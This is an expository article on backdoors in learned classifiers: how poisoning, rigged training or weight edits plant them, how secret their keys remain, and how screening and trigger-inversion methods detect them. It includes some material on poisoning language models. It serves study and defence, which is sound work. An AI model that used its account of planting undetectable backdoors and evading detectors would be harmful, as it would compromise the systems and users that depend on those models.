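# Backdoor key secrecy in learned classifiers

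## What a backdoor in a classifier is, and four questions about its secrecy

A backdoor in a classifier is a hidden mechanism that makes the classifier give an attacker's chosen output on certain inputs but behave normally on all others. The attacker keeps a secret, the backdoor key, that lets anyone who holds it produce those inputs at will. Computer scientists have built such backdoors since 2017 and have mostly judged them by whether the detection methods of the time caught them. Since 2022, some have also proved theorems about how well an attacker can hide a backdoor.

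A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and returns one label from a fixed list ("stop sign" or "speed limit", "approve" or "deny"). A developer chooses its architecture, meaning the number of layers of artificial neurons, their sizes and how they connect. A training algorithm then sets the classifier's weights, which are numbers, using training data, a collection of inputs that each come with a correct label. It adjusts the weights to bring the classifier's outputs closer to those labels. The developer then measures accuracy on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of the training. Because the trained classifier consists of often millions of numbers rather than handwritten rules, a reader cannot search it for a suspicious line as they might search ordinary program code.

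### The bank and its loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a bank that pays an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and outputs a decision to approve or refuse. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back, finds that it is as accurate as Snoogle promised, and starts using it.

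Snoogle has built in a backdoor. With the key, it can take any application and work out a slight change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. It sells this as a "profile-cleaning" service, telling a customer who would have asked for $20,000 to ask for, say, $20,013 instead. The altered application is a backdoor instance, an input that activates the backdoor. The change made to the original application is the trigger.

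The bank's accuracy test has almost no chance of exposing this, because it samples ordinary applications and backdoor instances are extremely rare among them. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign classifier to misread signs that carried a trigger such as a yellow Post-it note, and its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, give a reason for such small losses. They analyse a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two clouds of points after an attacker has shifted and relabelled a fraction of one cloud, a model simple enough to solve exactly. The change in accuracy on clean inputs shrinks with the square of that fraction, so halving the fraction quarters the change. To a first approximation, the altered points make the classifier slightly worse on one class and slightly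 better on the other, and the two effects cancel in the overall accuracy.

### Ways in, and what the defender is left holding

An attacker can get a backdoor into a classifier by poisoning the training data, by tampering with the training, or by editing the weights.

Poisoning requires the least access. The attacker adds a few mislabelled examples (poisoning samples) to the training data and doesn't touch the model. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an insider on the team that collects images for a face recognition system. In the paper's leading example, the key is a pair of ordinary reading glasses. The system identifies anyone who wears them as the person the attacker chose, and a different pair has no effect. For keys that consist of a visual pattern, around 50 poisoning samples in a training set of about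 600,000 made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time, although the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the data.

A small number of poisoned examples can backdoor much larger systems too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) studied language models, which produce text instead of picking a label. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

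If an insider poisons a defender's data, the defender is still in a fairly good position, at least in theory. They have all the evidence, because they hold the data and the weights and ran the training themselves. The difficulty is finding one poisoned image in 12,000.

The bank is worse off, because Snoogle controls the training. In the arrangement that Gu and colleagues analyse, the client specifies the network, the trainer sends back weights, and the client accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set reaches an agreed target. Before sending the weights, the trainer can add data, change the algorithm's settings or set the weights by hand. *Backdoors in ML Models*, MIT lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), adds that the trainer can also control the random numbers that training algorithms use, for instance to set the initial weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved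 that for certain simple networks, a trainer can use exactly the client's algorithm and data and still plant a backdoor by rigging only the random numbers.

Someone who downloads a finished model has the least information for judging it. They know nothing about its training and have only the weights and perhaps a public validation set. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that anyone can publish a model on a public repository such as Hugging Face. An attacker can directly alter some of a sound classifier's weights and upload the result.

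These routes overlap, since a dishonest trainer can use all of them. The key's secrecy probably depends less on the route than on what the defender can inspect afterwards.

### Black-box and white-box access, and what counts as efficient

A defender with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access can read the whole model, including its weights. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* links each kind of access to a different reason for outsourcing. A company without machine-learning expertise hands over its data and only tests the model it gets back. A company with the expertise but not the computing power would specify the architecture and examine the weights closely.

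Much of the security literature uses the same two terms for what the attacker knows, including *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues note the conflict and use both terms for what the defender knows, which is the sense that matters for hiding a backdoor.

A defender with unlimited time can find any key by trying every possible one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that this is true of its own construction, so the key holder has no advantage over an outsider with unlimited computation. The theorems therefore concern efficient defenders, meaning those that run in polynomial time. Their number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, where n is the security parameter, roughly the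 length of the key. If n goes from 100 to 200, a method that takes n³ steps goes from one million steps to eight million, while a method that tries all 2ⁿ keys takes about 10³⁰ times as long.

A probability is "negligible" if, for every fixed power k, it stays below 1/nᵏ once n is large enough. An efficient defender can repeat a test only polynomially many times, so if each attempt has a negligible chance of succeeding, the chance that any of them succeeds is also negligible.

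The simplest backdoor in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues adds a checksum to a classifier. The classifier derives n bits from the input, and the backdoor fires only if all of them match a secret pattern. For any given application, the chance that a random pattern matches is 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 100, a bank that tried a billion applications a second for the age of the universe would have less than one chance in a thousand of triggering the backdoor. The key holder can trigger it by changing at most about n entries of an application.

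A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has only a negligible difference between its probability of flagging an honestly trained model and its probability of flagging a backdoored one. The test may have black-box or white-box access, and the white-box guarantee is stronger because anyone who holds the weights can also run the model. A theorem proving undetectability describes what happens as n grows, so it does not by itself establish how hard a particular model is to inspect. It also assumes that some mathematical problem is hard, which nearly everyone in cryptography believes but nobody has proved.

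### Four questions that "secret" runs together

People who call a backdoor secret may mean any of four things. A backdoor can be secret in one of these senses but not in another, as one example for each question shows.

1. Can the defender tell that the model has a backdoor? No efficient test can, even with the weights open, for a backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hide in the random weights of a simple network (the random-features backdoor).
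2. Can the defender find an input that fires it? Not efficiently, if the backdoor fires only on a valid digital signature, even though someone who reads the weights may well notice the signature check.
3. Can someone who has seen one backdoor instance make others? Yes, for the random-features backdoor: the key holder adds the same secret vector to every input, so one original and its altered version give the vector away by subtraction.
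4. Can someone without the key get the same effect by another route? Yes, again for the random-features backdoor: Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation, report that an outsider can efficiently do better than the key holder.

The random-features backdoor passes the hardest detection test but fails the last two tests. The signature backdoor can be obvious to a white-box defender, but seeing any number of its instances does not help anyone forge a new one. The checksum backdoor withstands only black-box testing. Someone who inspects the model can see the checksum and learn how to satisfy it, and someone with enough backdoor instances can also work out the pattern.

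Specialists sometimes conflate these questions too. Goldwasser and colleagues use "non-replicability" to mean that someone who has already seen backdoor instances cannot produce a new one. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use the same word to mean that it is hard to produce an instance from the model alone. This is a weaker requirement because the outsider has not seen any backdoor instances.

Which question matters depends on who is asking. A bank that can still refuse delivery wants to know whether the classifier has a backdoor at all. A bank already using the classifier would also like an example of an application that triggers the backdoor, to see what the attack looks like. A customer who has paid for one "cleaned" profile might want to know whether it can help them clean other profiles and sell that service in competition with Snoogle. If outsiders can flip the bank's decisions just as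 easily without the key, the key is of little use, however well Snoogle has hidden it.

### Adversarial examples

Another route is possible because even honestly trained classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the classifier gets right. Gu and colleagues describe them as "bugs in non-malicious models". Researchers demonstrated adversarial examples in spam filters in 2004 and in image-recognising neural networks about a decade later.

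They are also open to anyone. Someone with the weights can search for a suitable change by optimisation, and Vassilev and colleagues list several methods that need only query access. They add that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences.

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues give a short version of an argument that some adversarial examples are close to unavoidable. Suppose an input consists of n yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely, and the classifier is wrong on just 1% of them. A theorem of Talagrand's on high-dimensional spaces then implies that almost every input can be turned into one the classifier gets wrong by changing at most some constant times √n features. With 10,000 features, that is on the order of 100 changes. The argument doesn't cover every input, and it assumes that the features are independent, which the entries of a real loan application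 are not.

A backdoor instance can look just like an adversarial example, since both are slightly altered inputs that the classifier mislabels. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish them by where they come from and who can make them. Making a backdoor instance requires the key. An attacker can plant a backdoor even where the honest training method guarantees a classifier free of adversarial examples. Proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm does not rule out a backdoor, because the attacker can hide it in the random numbers the algorithm uses. A backdoor can also work with much smaller changes to the input. Naturally occurring adversarial examples need a change of about √d, where d is the number of entries in the input, whereas a backdoor can work with a change of d raised to some small power. If that power is a quarter and d = 10,000, the backdoor needs a change of roughly 10, compared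 with 100 for a naturally occurring adversarial example.

Because of this resemblance, a defender learns little from finding one strange input. If the bank discovers an application where a trivial change turns a refusal into an approval, it may have found Snoogle's backdoor or an ordinary flaw. Inspecting the training data has a similar problem. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack.

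The same resemblance limits what Snoogle can charge. A patient customer who can query the classifier might find a change that gets the loan approved without paying anyone. The service is worth the fee only if the key produces smaller changes than the customer could find alone, or produces them more reliably.

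## How the key determines which inputs are backdoor instances

Chen and colleagues define a backdoor attacker by a target label, a key k, and a function Σ that turns a key into a set of inputs. The target label is the output the attacker wants, such as the name of a chief executive whose face opens every door in a building. Σ(k) is the trigger set, and its members are the backdoor instances. The attack success rate is the share of Σ(k) to which the classifier assigns the target label. The attacker wants this rate to be high, for example above 90%.

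The definition follows the pattern of backdoors in ordinary software, which often include a password that only their author knows. Chen and colleagues remark that the key k can be secret in the same way, so that only the attacker knows Σ(k) and can generate backdoor instances.

The attacker chooses Σ(k), the set of backdoor instances for key k, but training determines which inputs receive the target label. The definition doesn't guarantee that the two sets are equal, so treating them as equal is an assumption. Some members of Σ(k) may not receive the target label, and inputs far outside Σ(k) may receive it. If many outside inputs do, keeping k secret does little to stop others from triggering the backdoor.

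### Photo keys and pattern keys

The simplest key is a single input, which Chen and colleagues call an input-instance key. In face recognition it is one photograph, for instance of the attacker. A camera never takes exactly the same picture twice, so the trigger set also contains noisy copies of the photo:

Σ(k) = { clip(k + δ) : every entry of δ lies between −5 and 5 }

Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. The noise δ shifts every value slightly, and "clip" sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 255 to 255. To a person, all the members look like the same photo.

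A pattern key is an image of something that the attacker can combine with any face. The trigger set is then every photo x after a function Π has put the pattern into it. Chen and colleagues blended some patterns over the whole picture:

Π(k, x) = α·k + (1 − α)·x

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows in the photo. With α = 0.2, a pixel value of 100 in the photo and 200 in the pattern give 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. The patterns tested were a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. For glasses, the function replaces the pixels that the glasses cover and leaves the rest of the photo unchanged.

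Both kinds of key yield enormous trigger sets. Chen and colleagues' main network took 47-by-55-pixel pictures as input, each with 7,755 colour values. If the noise at each colour value can be any of 11 whole numbers, a photo key yields up to 11⁷⁷⁵⁵ images, or about 10⁸⁰⁷⁶. A glasses key that covers a tenth of the picture and leaves the rest free yields about 10¹⁶⁸⁰⁰. There are about 10¹⁸⁶⁷⁶ possible pictures of that size, so a randomly generated one has essentially no chance of being in either set.

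A photo key makes the classifier identify one person's face as the target, whereas a pattern key, such as a pair of glasses, works for anyone who wears it, so the attacker can share or sell the key.

A pair of glasses is also much easier to guess than a noise pattern. Chen and colleagues picked theirs from images on the internet and note that commodity glasses would work. If shops sold 100,000 models, choosing one would give about 17 bits of secrecy, fewer than a random four-letter password of upper- and lower-case letters. A stranger might wear the right pair by accident. A random-noise pattern of 7,755 values would give the full 62,040 bits of secrecy only if the classifier required an exact match.

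### The face-recognition experiments

Chen and colleagues took roughly 600,000 images from YouTube videos of 1,283 people. They trained a nine-layer network called DeepID from scratch. Without poisoning, it correctly identified the person in 97.83% of test images. When they measured attacks, they counted a prediction only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85.

For the photo key, each of ten runs used a random photo and a random target person, and added five noisy copies of the photo to the training data under the target's name. The network was then tested on the original photo and 20 new noisy copies. The success rate was 100% in every run, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%. Five examples are a tiny sample of 10⁸⁰⁷⁶ images, so the network had clearly generalised from them to the surrounding region.

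Patterns needed more poisoning samples. With medium-sized glasses, 57 samples gave a success rate of around 90%, and clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 98.00%. With the random-noise pattern, 115 samples gave a success rate of more than 97%. When Chen and colleagues submitted the blended patterns alone, without a face, the network always returned the target label.

Results with real glasses were less predictable. The researchers photographed five friends from five angles, each wearing a pair of sunglasses and a pair of reading glasses. They excluded the person being tested from the poisoning samples to see whether the backdoor worked on new faces. With the sunglasses, the attack reached 100% success for two of the five people after 40 poisoning samples, but still fell short for others after 200. The reading glasses worked less well. The attacker wants any face wearing the glasses to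 trigger the backdoor, but in these tests only some faces did so reliably.

### What the wrong-key test measures

Chen and colleagues also tested wrong keys by making inputs with a different photo, pattern or pair of glasses. In every test, 0% of these inputs received the target label, even when they dropped the probability threshold. The paper shows two of the wrong keys, a pair of reading glasses and a pair of sunglasses.

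This is decent evidence that the key is specific and that the network had not learned to identify anyone in glasses as the target person. An attacker needs a specific key because a system that kept mistaking ordinary glasses-wearers for the chief executive would soon attract attention.

Failing to trigger the backdoor with a few random patterns is only weak evidence that the key is secret. If one pattern in a hundred triggers it, someone who tries ten at random has about a 90% chance of finding none that work. Testing each pattern on thousands of faces doesn't help much, because it still tests only ten keys.

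A determined defender with access to the weights would use trigger inversion rather than try patterns at random. They can calculate which changes to an image raise the score of a given label, apply those changes, and repeat the process to raise the score further.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, tested what an outsider could do with the model but without the key or the training data. They used the model to generate altered images with suspicious patches of colour, picked out those patches by eye, and pasted them, or plain squares of the same colour, onto other images. The new triggers worked about as well as the original and sometimes better. The procedure failed on honestly trained classifiers, which suggests it exploited the poisoning.

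They conclude that "there is no such thing as a secret backdoor in poisoned classifiers". This goes further than their evidence, because their method deals with triggers that cover a patch of the image and, as they acknowledge, does not directly apply to blended patterns like those of Chen and colleagues. But their evidence does undercut any inference from the 0% result to secrecy, since a wrong key built using the model can succeed where one picked by hand fails.

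### Near-miss keys

An outsider who knows roughly what the key looks like may be able to activate the backdoor without the exact key. How close their guess must be varies a lot between triggers.

Some backdoors respond reliably only to inputs whose trigger closely matches the original. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained a classifier to respond to a black and grey square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of small photos. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also cut success sharply, but brightening them did not. The backdoor therefore still accepted a range of keys, those with grey pixels as bright as the original's or brighter. The tolerance also depends on the training data. When the poisoning samples showed the trigger in varied positions and sizes, the classifier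 accepted more variation.

Other backdoors also respond to altered versions of the trigger. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, tested a face-recognition network for 2,622 people that other researchers had backdoored with a square patch. The exact patch had a success rate of 89%. They then shifted, rotated, resized, recoloured and partly covered it. For most of these changes, the success rate fell gradually as the change grew, and imperceptible changes never brought it below 50%. Shrinking the patch lowered the success rate more than enlarging it, and covering its centre or upper left lowered it more than removing the same number of pixels at random. A few altered patches, including some with higher contrast, worked better than the original. Printed patches that eight volunteers held up to a webcam had similar success rates.

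The gradual decline probably matters more for secrecy than the exact tolerances. A well-designed password check rejects a guess that is one letter off in the same way as one that is completely wrong. If a classifier's backdoor succeeds more often as guesses get closer to the key, an outsider who can test many images can tell whether their guesses are improving.

In a second network, which estimated age from a photo, the key barely controlled the outcome. Pasquini and Böhme found that at least 40% of the photos received the target label, "0–2 years", even with the patch fully covered. The original network was right only about 55% of the time, and after poisoning, almost all of the network's errors went to the target label. A defender could notice this concentration of errors without knowing anything about the patch.

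Inexact triggers also seem to activate backdoors in language models. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft found that partial, corrupted or approximate versions of a trigger phrase often worked, although in theory only the exact phrase should. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different trigger words could also produce harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

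A neural image classifier turns each image into a list of internal numbers, its features, before it chooses a label. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) propose that poisoned training teaches the network to give the target label to a region of feature space that many different images can reach. They compare this to a hash function, which also maps many inputs to one output. Cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output, but training a network on poisoned data offers no such protection.

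To test whether other image changes could also activate a backdoor, researchers measured the average shift in features that the known trigger caused, then searched for changes that produced the same shift. On one network with a blended trigger, the original trigger succeeded 84% of the time and the alternatives 99.5%. In other tests, they retrained backdoored networks to ignore the original trigger, and the alternatives often still worked.

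This search started from the real key and made a separate change for each image, so it did not give outsiders a reusable key. Abad and colleagues also ran an ordinary search for the target label without using the key. With the same kind of blended trigger, it succeeded 97% of the time, using changes of at most 8 out of 255 per colour value. But they point out that such a search might be exploiting the network's ordinary weakness to adversarial examples rather than the backdoor.

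*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) takes the attacker's perspective and reports that a backdoor learned from one trigger can respond to a family of triggers absent from the training data. Blocking one known trigger may therefore leave the backdoor usable, and the attacker's key is only one of several that activate it.

### What poisoning gives away

An attacker who poisons training data has to place members of the trigger set, or something close to them, where the defender may inspect them.

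When the key is a photo, the poisoning samples are random members of Σ(k). A defender who finds one has a close copy of the key, because each colour value in the sample is within 5 of the corresponding value in k. The sample's label also reveals the target.

A defender can recover a blended pattern by averaging poisoning samples and subtracting the average face. Each sample is α·k + (1 − α)·x, where the pattern k stays the same and the face x varies. Averaging n samples preserves the pattern and blurs the faces together, with the remaining individual differences shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Subtracting an average of clean faces, scaled by 1 − α, leaves a faint copy of the pattern. If the key is a pair of glasses, the defender can see without any calculation that dozens of different people are wearing the same pair.

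All this assumes the defender has already identified the poisoning samples. Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can make the pattern fainter in the training samples than in the backdoor instances, so that a human reviewer is unlikely to spot it in the training samples.

The wrong name on a poisoning sample is harder to disguise. In the pattern attacks, each sample shows some arbitrary person under the target's name. The data set averages about 470 images per person, so 57 poisoning samples would make up around a tenth of the target's images. A reviewer who opened the target's folder would probably notice the strangers, but one who sampled 10,000 images at random from the whole data set would find only about one poisoning sample.

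Deleting the training data may not be enough to hide the key either. Microsoft found that text leaked by backdoored language models resembles the poisoning samples more closely than it resembles the clean data. Someone with only the finished model can use this to recover some of those samples and greatly narrow the search for the trigger.

A dishonest trainer such as Snoogle avoids much of this exposure, because the bank need never see what went into the training.

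### Screening the data

Chen and colleagues tried two simple filters, and both failed. The first counted the images under each label, because poisoning should raise the target label's count. But the clean data were already so uneven that a few dozen extra images did not stand out.

The second filter removed outliers by measuring each training image's pixel distance from the average of all the training images and discarding the furthest 5%, or 30,000 images in a data set of 600,000. In tests with photo keys and with faintly blended glasses, it removed none of the poisoning samples. This isn't very surprising, since differences in lighting and background probably change the pixel distance far more than slight noise or a faint pair of glasses does.

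They also considered a defender with a large stock of clean data. They took VGG-Face, a 38-layer network with its first 37 layers pretrained on clean photos, and trained only the last layer on the poisoned set. Five poisoning samples were still enough for a photo key. Faintly blended sunglasses needed about ten times as many samples as before, but the random-noise pattern became easier to plant, needing only 11 samples to reach 99.86%.

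Later screening methods do better, mostly because they compare the features inside a trained network instead of raw pixels. In *RPP* (2026), nine existing methods found 77% to 97% of the samples poisoned with a blended pattern, but they also flagged 5% to 20% of the clean samples. On Chen and colleagues' data, flagging even 5% of the clean images would mean discarding about 30,000 of them to catch 57 poisoned ones. Against one newer attack, five of the nine methods found less than a quarter of the poisoned samples.

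The best recent results come from *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Its method first trains a network on the suspect data, including any backdoor images. It then approximates each image's features with a weighted mixture of the features of trusted images with the same label. The residual is the part the mixture cannot reproduce. Because an unusual but innocent photo can also leave a large residual, the method checks whether many images under one label have residuals that point in the same direction, as they should if they share a trigger. It then flags the images that lie furthest along that direction.

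Yang and colleagues tested this detector on twelve attacks and three image collections. It found at least 98% of the poisoning samples in every setting, and all of them when the trigger was a plain blended pattern. On average it flagged fewer than 2% of clean images, and it removed nothing from unpoisoned data. After they removed the flagged images and retrained the classifier, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time on average. Each of the eight older detectors they compared missed more than a fifth of the poisoning samples from at least one attack on each collection.

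These results suggest that poisoning is a poor way to keep a key secret, at least where the defender meets the method's requirements. The method assumes a single target label and, by default, 30 trusted images per label, so for 1,283 people someone has to verify 38,490 photos. The poisoned share also matters, and in these tests it was roughly a tenth or more of the images under the target label. The 57 glasses samples of Chen and colleagues would be in about that range, but the five samples of a photo key would be only about 1%, and a direction shared by five images is harder to detect than one shared by hundreds.

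Poisoning fewer samples also helps the attacker after training. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports that methods that examine the finished model generally detect more backdoors at higher poisoning rates. Its detection figures were low because it deliberately used a low rate, whereas the papers that introduced the older methods used much higher rates.

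Screening can also fail when the developer trains only part of a network, as in the VGG-Face test. In *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), a method called confusion training could not cleanly separate poisoned from clean images when only the last three layers were trainable. The method relies on poisoned images being the ones the network still fits easily after a deliberate disruption, but here many clean images were just as easy to fit.

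Poisoned data may not look unusual when there is a lot of it. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) studied models that learn from images paired with captions. Detection methods that compared an image's features with those of its nearest neighbours worked well when poisoning was rare. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the poisoned images were one another's neighbours, and one of the methods rated all of them less suspicious than the clean images. Comparing each image with a wider neighbourhood restored detection.

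Something similar happens with text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that discards passages a language model finds surprising. With false alarms limited to 5%, it caught at most 2.8% of the poisoned examples, because these were less surprising than the clean ones. A second filter discarded examples that a model still predicted badly after training on the poisoned data. On two of the three tasks, the model predicted practically every poisoned example better than every clean one, so the filter discarded clean examples instead. Discarding the best-predicted examples would have caught nearly all the poisoned ones, but a defender would have to know in advance to do this.

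## How defenders search for triggers without the key

Someone who downloads a finished classifier has no training data to screen. They can run it on test inputs or use its weights to reconstruct a trigger. Random inputs almost never activate a carefully built backdoor, but searches that use the weights find many of the backdoors that networks learn from poisoned data.

### Testing for a checksum backdoor

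In the checksum backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, Snoogle divides the entries of a loan application into n blocks and secretly picks a random bit for each block. The altered classifier counts how many entries in each block are zero or positive. The block's parity is 1 if that count is odd and 0 if it is even. If every parity matches its secret bit, the backdoor activates, and the sign of one designated entry decides the output. Otherwise the classifier gives its normal answer.

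Suppose an application has 12 entries in three blocks, and the secret bits are 1, 0 and 1. (Developers often rescale entries so that the average is zero, and the sign then shows whether a value is above or below average.) If the blocks contain 3, 1 and 2 non-negative entries, their parities are 1, 1 and 0, so only the first block matches its secret bit. Flipping the sign of any one entry in a block changes its parity, so the key holder flips one entry in each of the other two blocks, and the backdoor fires. With n blocks, this takes at most n flips, and n/2 on average. Choosing the output as well takes at most one more flip.

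Without the key, each block of a random input has a 1 in 2 chance of matching, so the whole input fires the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 20 that is about one input in 1.05 million, and a million random tests have a 61% chance of finding an instance:

1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.61

With n = 40, a tester would need about a trillion tests to expect one success, roughly a million times as many as with n = 20. The key holder would need at most 20 more flips. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest an n of around 2,000.

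These figures are for test inputs whose signs vary at random. The signs in real applications may vary much less. A million applications with the same signs also have the same parities, so they amount to a single test for this backdoor.

An input that matches 39 of 40 secret bits gets the same normal answer as one that matches none, so the tester can't learn from near misses as they can with many patch triggers.

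Someone with the weights can still copy the checksum's secret bits out of its circuit, which sits beside the original network. Someone with only backdoor instances needs about as many of them as an application has entries. All instances satisfy the same n parity equations, so that many are enough to recover the equations with ordinary linear algebra.

### What a clean test result proves

If the backdoor fires on a share p of random inputs, the chance that it never fires in N random tests is (1 − p)ᴺ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. If the bank runs N tests and the backdoor never fires, the bank can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/N, or 0.03% after 10,000 tests.

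The bank learns from this that ordinary customers will rarely set off a backdoor by accident. But it doesn't learn whether backdoor instances exist, and Snoogle doesn't pick applications at random. A classifier without a backdoor and one with a 40-bit checksum would almost certainly both pass. The bank would need more than three trillion tests to bring the limit down to 2⁻⁴⁰, and even that would leave room for an enormous number of backdoor instances.

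The calculation also assumes that the bank would recognise a backdoor instance if a test hit one. Even without poisoning, the face-recognition network of Chen and colleagues got about 2% of its test images wrong, equivalent to some 217 errors in 10,000, so one more wrong answer would not stand out.

### Trigger inversion

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) set up trigger inversion as a precise optimisation problem, and much of the later work on image classifiers builds on it.

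For each label t, the method looks for a single patch that makes the classifier assign t to every image in a clean sample. A mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 (keep the pixel) and 1 (replace it), and a pattern Δ supplies the replacement colours. The method then looks for the m and Δ that minimise

Σₓ loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ·‖m‖₁

The sum runs over the clean images x, and the loss is small when the classifier f labels the altered image t. The size penalty ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of replaced pixels, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The method starts with an arbitrary mask and pattern and adjusts them in small steps to lower the total.

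Even an honest classifier usually has a solution for every label, because a patch that covers most of a photo can simply replace it with a different photo. The evidence of a backdoor is therefore a label whose patch is much smaller than the others. Wang and colleagues take the median mask size across the labels and the median distance from that median, known as the MAD, and calculate for each label

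anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The method flags a label as a backdoor target if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose a classifier has ten labels, the median mask size is 82 pixels and the MAD is 10. A label with a 9-pixel mask has an index of 73/14.8, or about 4.9, so the method flags it. A label with a 62-pixel mask has an index of about 1.3, which is below the threshold.

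Searching for the smallest patch that makes a classifier give every input the same label works well when the trigger is small, such as the Post-it note that Gu and colleagues put on traffic signs. In a classifier without a backdoor, getting every kind of sign labeled as a speed limit takes a large change, because the patch has to outweigh the features that identify each sign. Poisoned training teaches the classifier to respond to a small patch despite those features. The attacker's patch is one of the candidates in the search, so the smallest patch that works at least as well can't be larger than the attacker's, although the search may fail to find it.

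### Triggers that the patch search misses

A blended pattern changes every pixel, so its mask may be as large as the masks for labels without a backdoor, in which case the outlier rule would not flag it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) add in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that blended triggers leave only subtle traces and often resemble ordinary variation between images.

The search also assumes that one patch works on all images, but there may be no such patch if the attacker's change depends on the input. In the checksum backdoor, an extreme case, a fixed patch would have to overwrite every entry of the application, because any sign left free could spoil its block's parity. The checksum also consists of gates that jump between 0 and 1, so a small change to the input almost never changes their output, and the search has no direction to follow. An automated patch search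 would probably miss this backdoor, though a person reading the network could find it quickly.

The outlier rule needs several labels to compare, and the bank's classifier has only two. With two labels, both patch sizes are equally far from the median, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is then always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one of the patches is. The bank could still run the search, but it would have to judge the sizes another way, for instance by comparing them with results from classifiers it had trained itself.

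Classifiers with many labels are slow to check. The face-recognition system of Chen and colleagues would need 1,283 separate searches, one for each label. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method called K-Arm, which runs a few search steps at a time on whichever label looks most promising, based on how small its trigger is and how fast it is shrinking. K-Arm also sometimes picks a label at random, so the other labels can still be searched. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with searching every label in full.

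### Searching beyond pixels

Later tools drop the assumption that the trigger is a patch of pixels. *FeatureRE*, the method of *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), looks for what backdoor instances have in common inside the network. Two photos with a vintage filter may share hardly any pixels, but if the filter is the trigger, they probably agree on a few of the network's features. FeatureRE describes this agreement with a second mask m and pattern t, which apply to the list of features a:

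H = { a : m·a = m·t }

H contains every feature list that matches the pattern wherever the mask is 1. The tool searches for H and for a function that alters ordinary images so that their features fall in or near H and the classifier gives them the target label. This function can be much more flexible than a patch, so the search can find a trigger that is a filter. A limit on the size of the feature mask replaces the old limit on the number of pixels. Reese and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 93% in tests that included patches and a trigger that warps the image.

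UNICORN, another tool that Reese and colleagues describe, treats every trigger as a replacement in some representation of the image. A patch replaces pixels, while another trigger might replace some of the frequencies that make up the image. UNICORN searches for the representation together with the mask and pattern. Across eight kinds of attack, the triggers it found succeeded 95.6% of the time on average. This success rate alone doesn't show how reliably UNICORN distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones, because an effective trigger might also exist in a clean model.

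Some attackers split the key into two parts. For models that answer questions about pictures, a backdoor can require both a patch in the picture and a word in the question, so a search through pictures alone finds nothing. A method called TIJO searches for both parts together. It raised the detection score for these backdoors from 0.60 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A team at Indiana University also studied why trigger inversion works as often as it does. They found that outputs tend to change only slowly around backdoor instances, which gives the search a broad target. They also proved that the distance between a backdoored model's task and the clean task depends partly on how many inputs the trigger works on, and they linked a greater distance to easier detection. A trigger that tolerates variation is convenient for the attacker, but it works on more inputs, which helps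 the defender.

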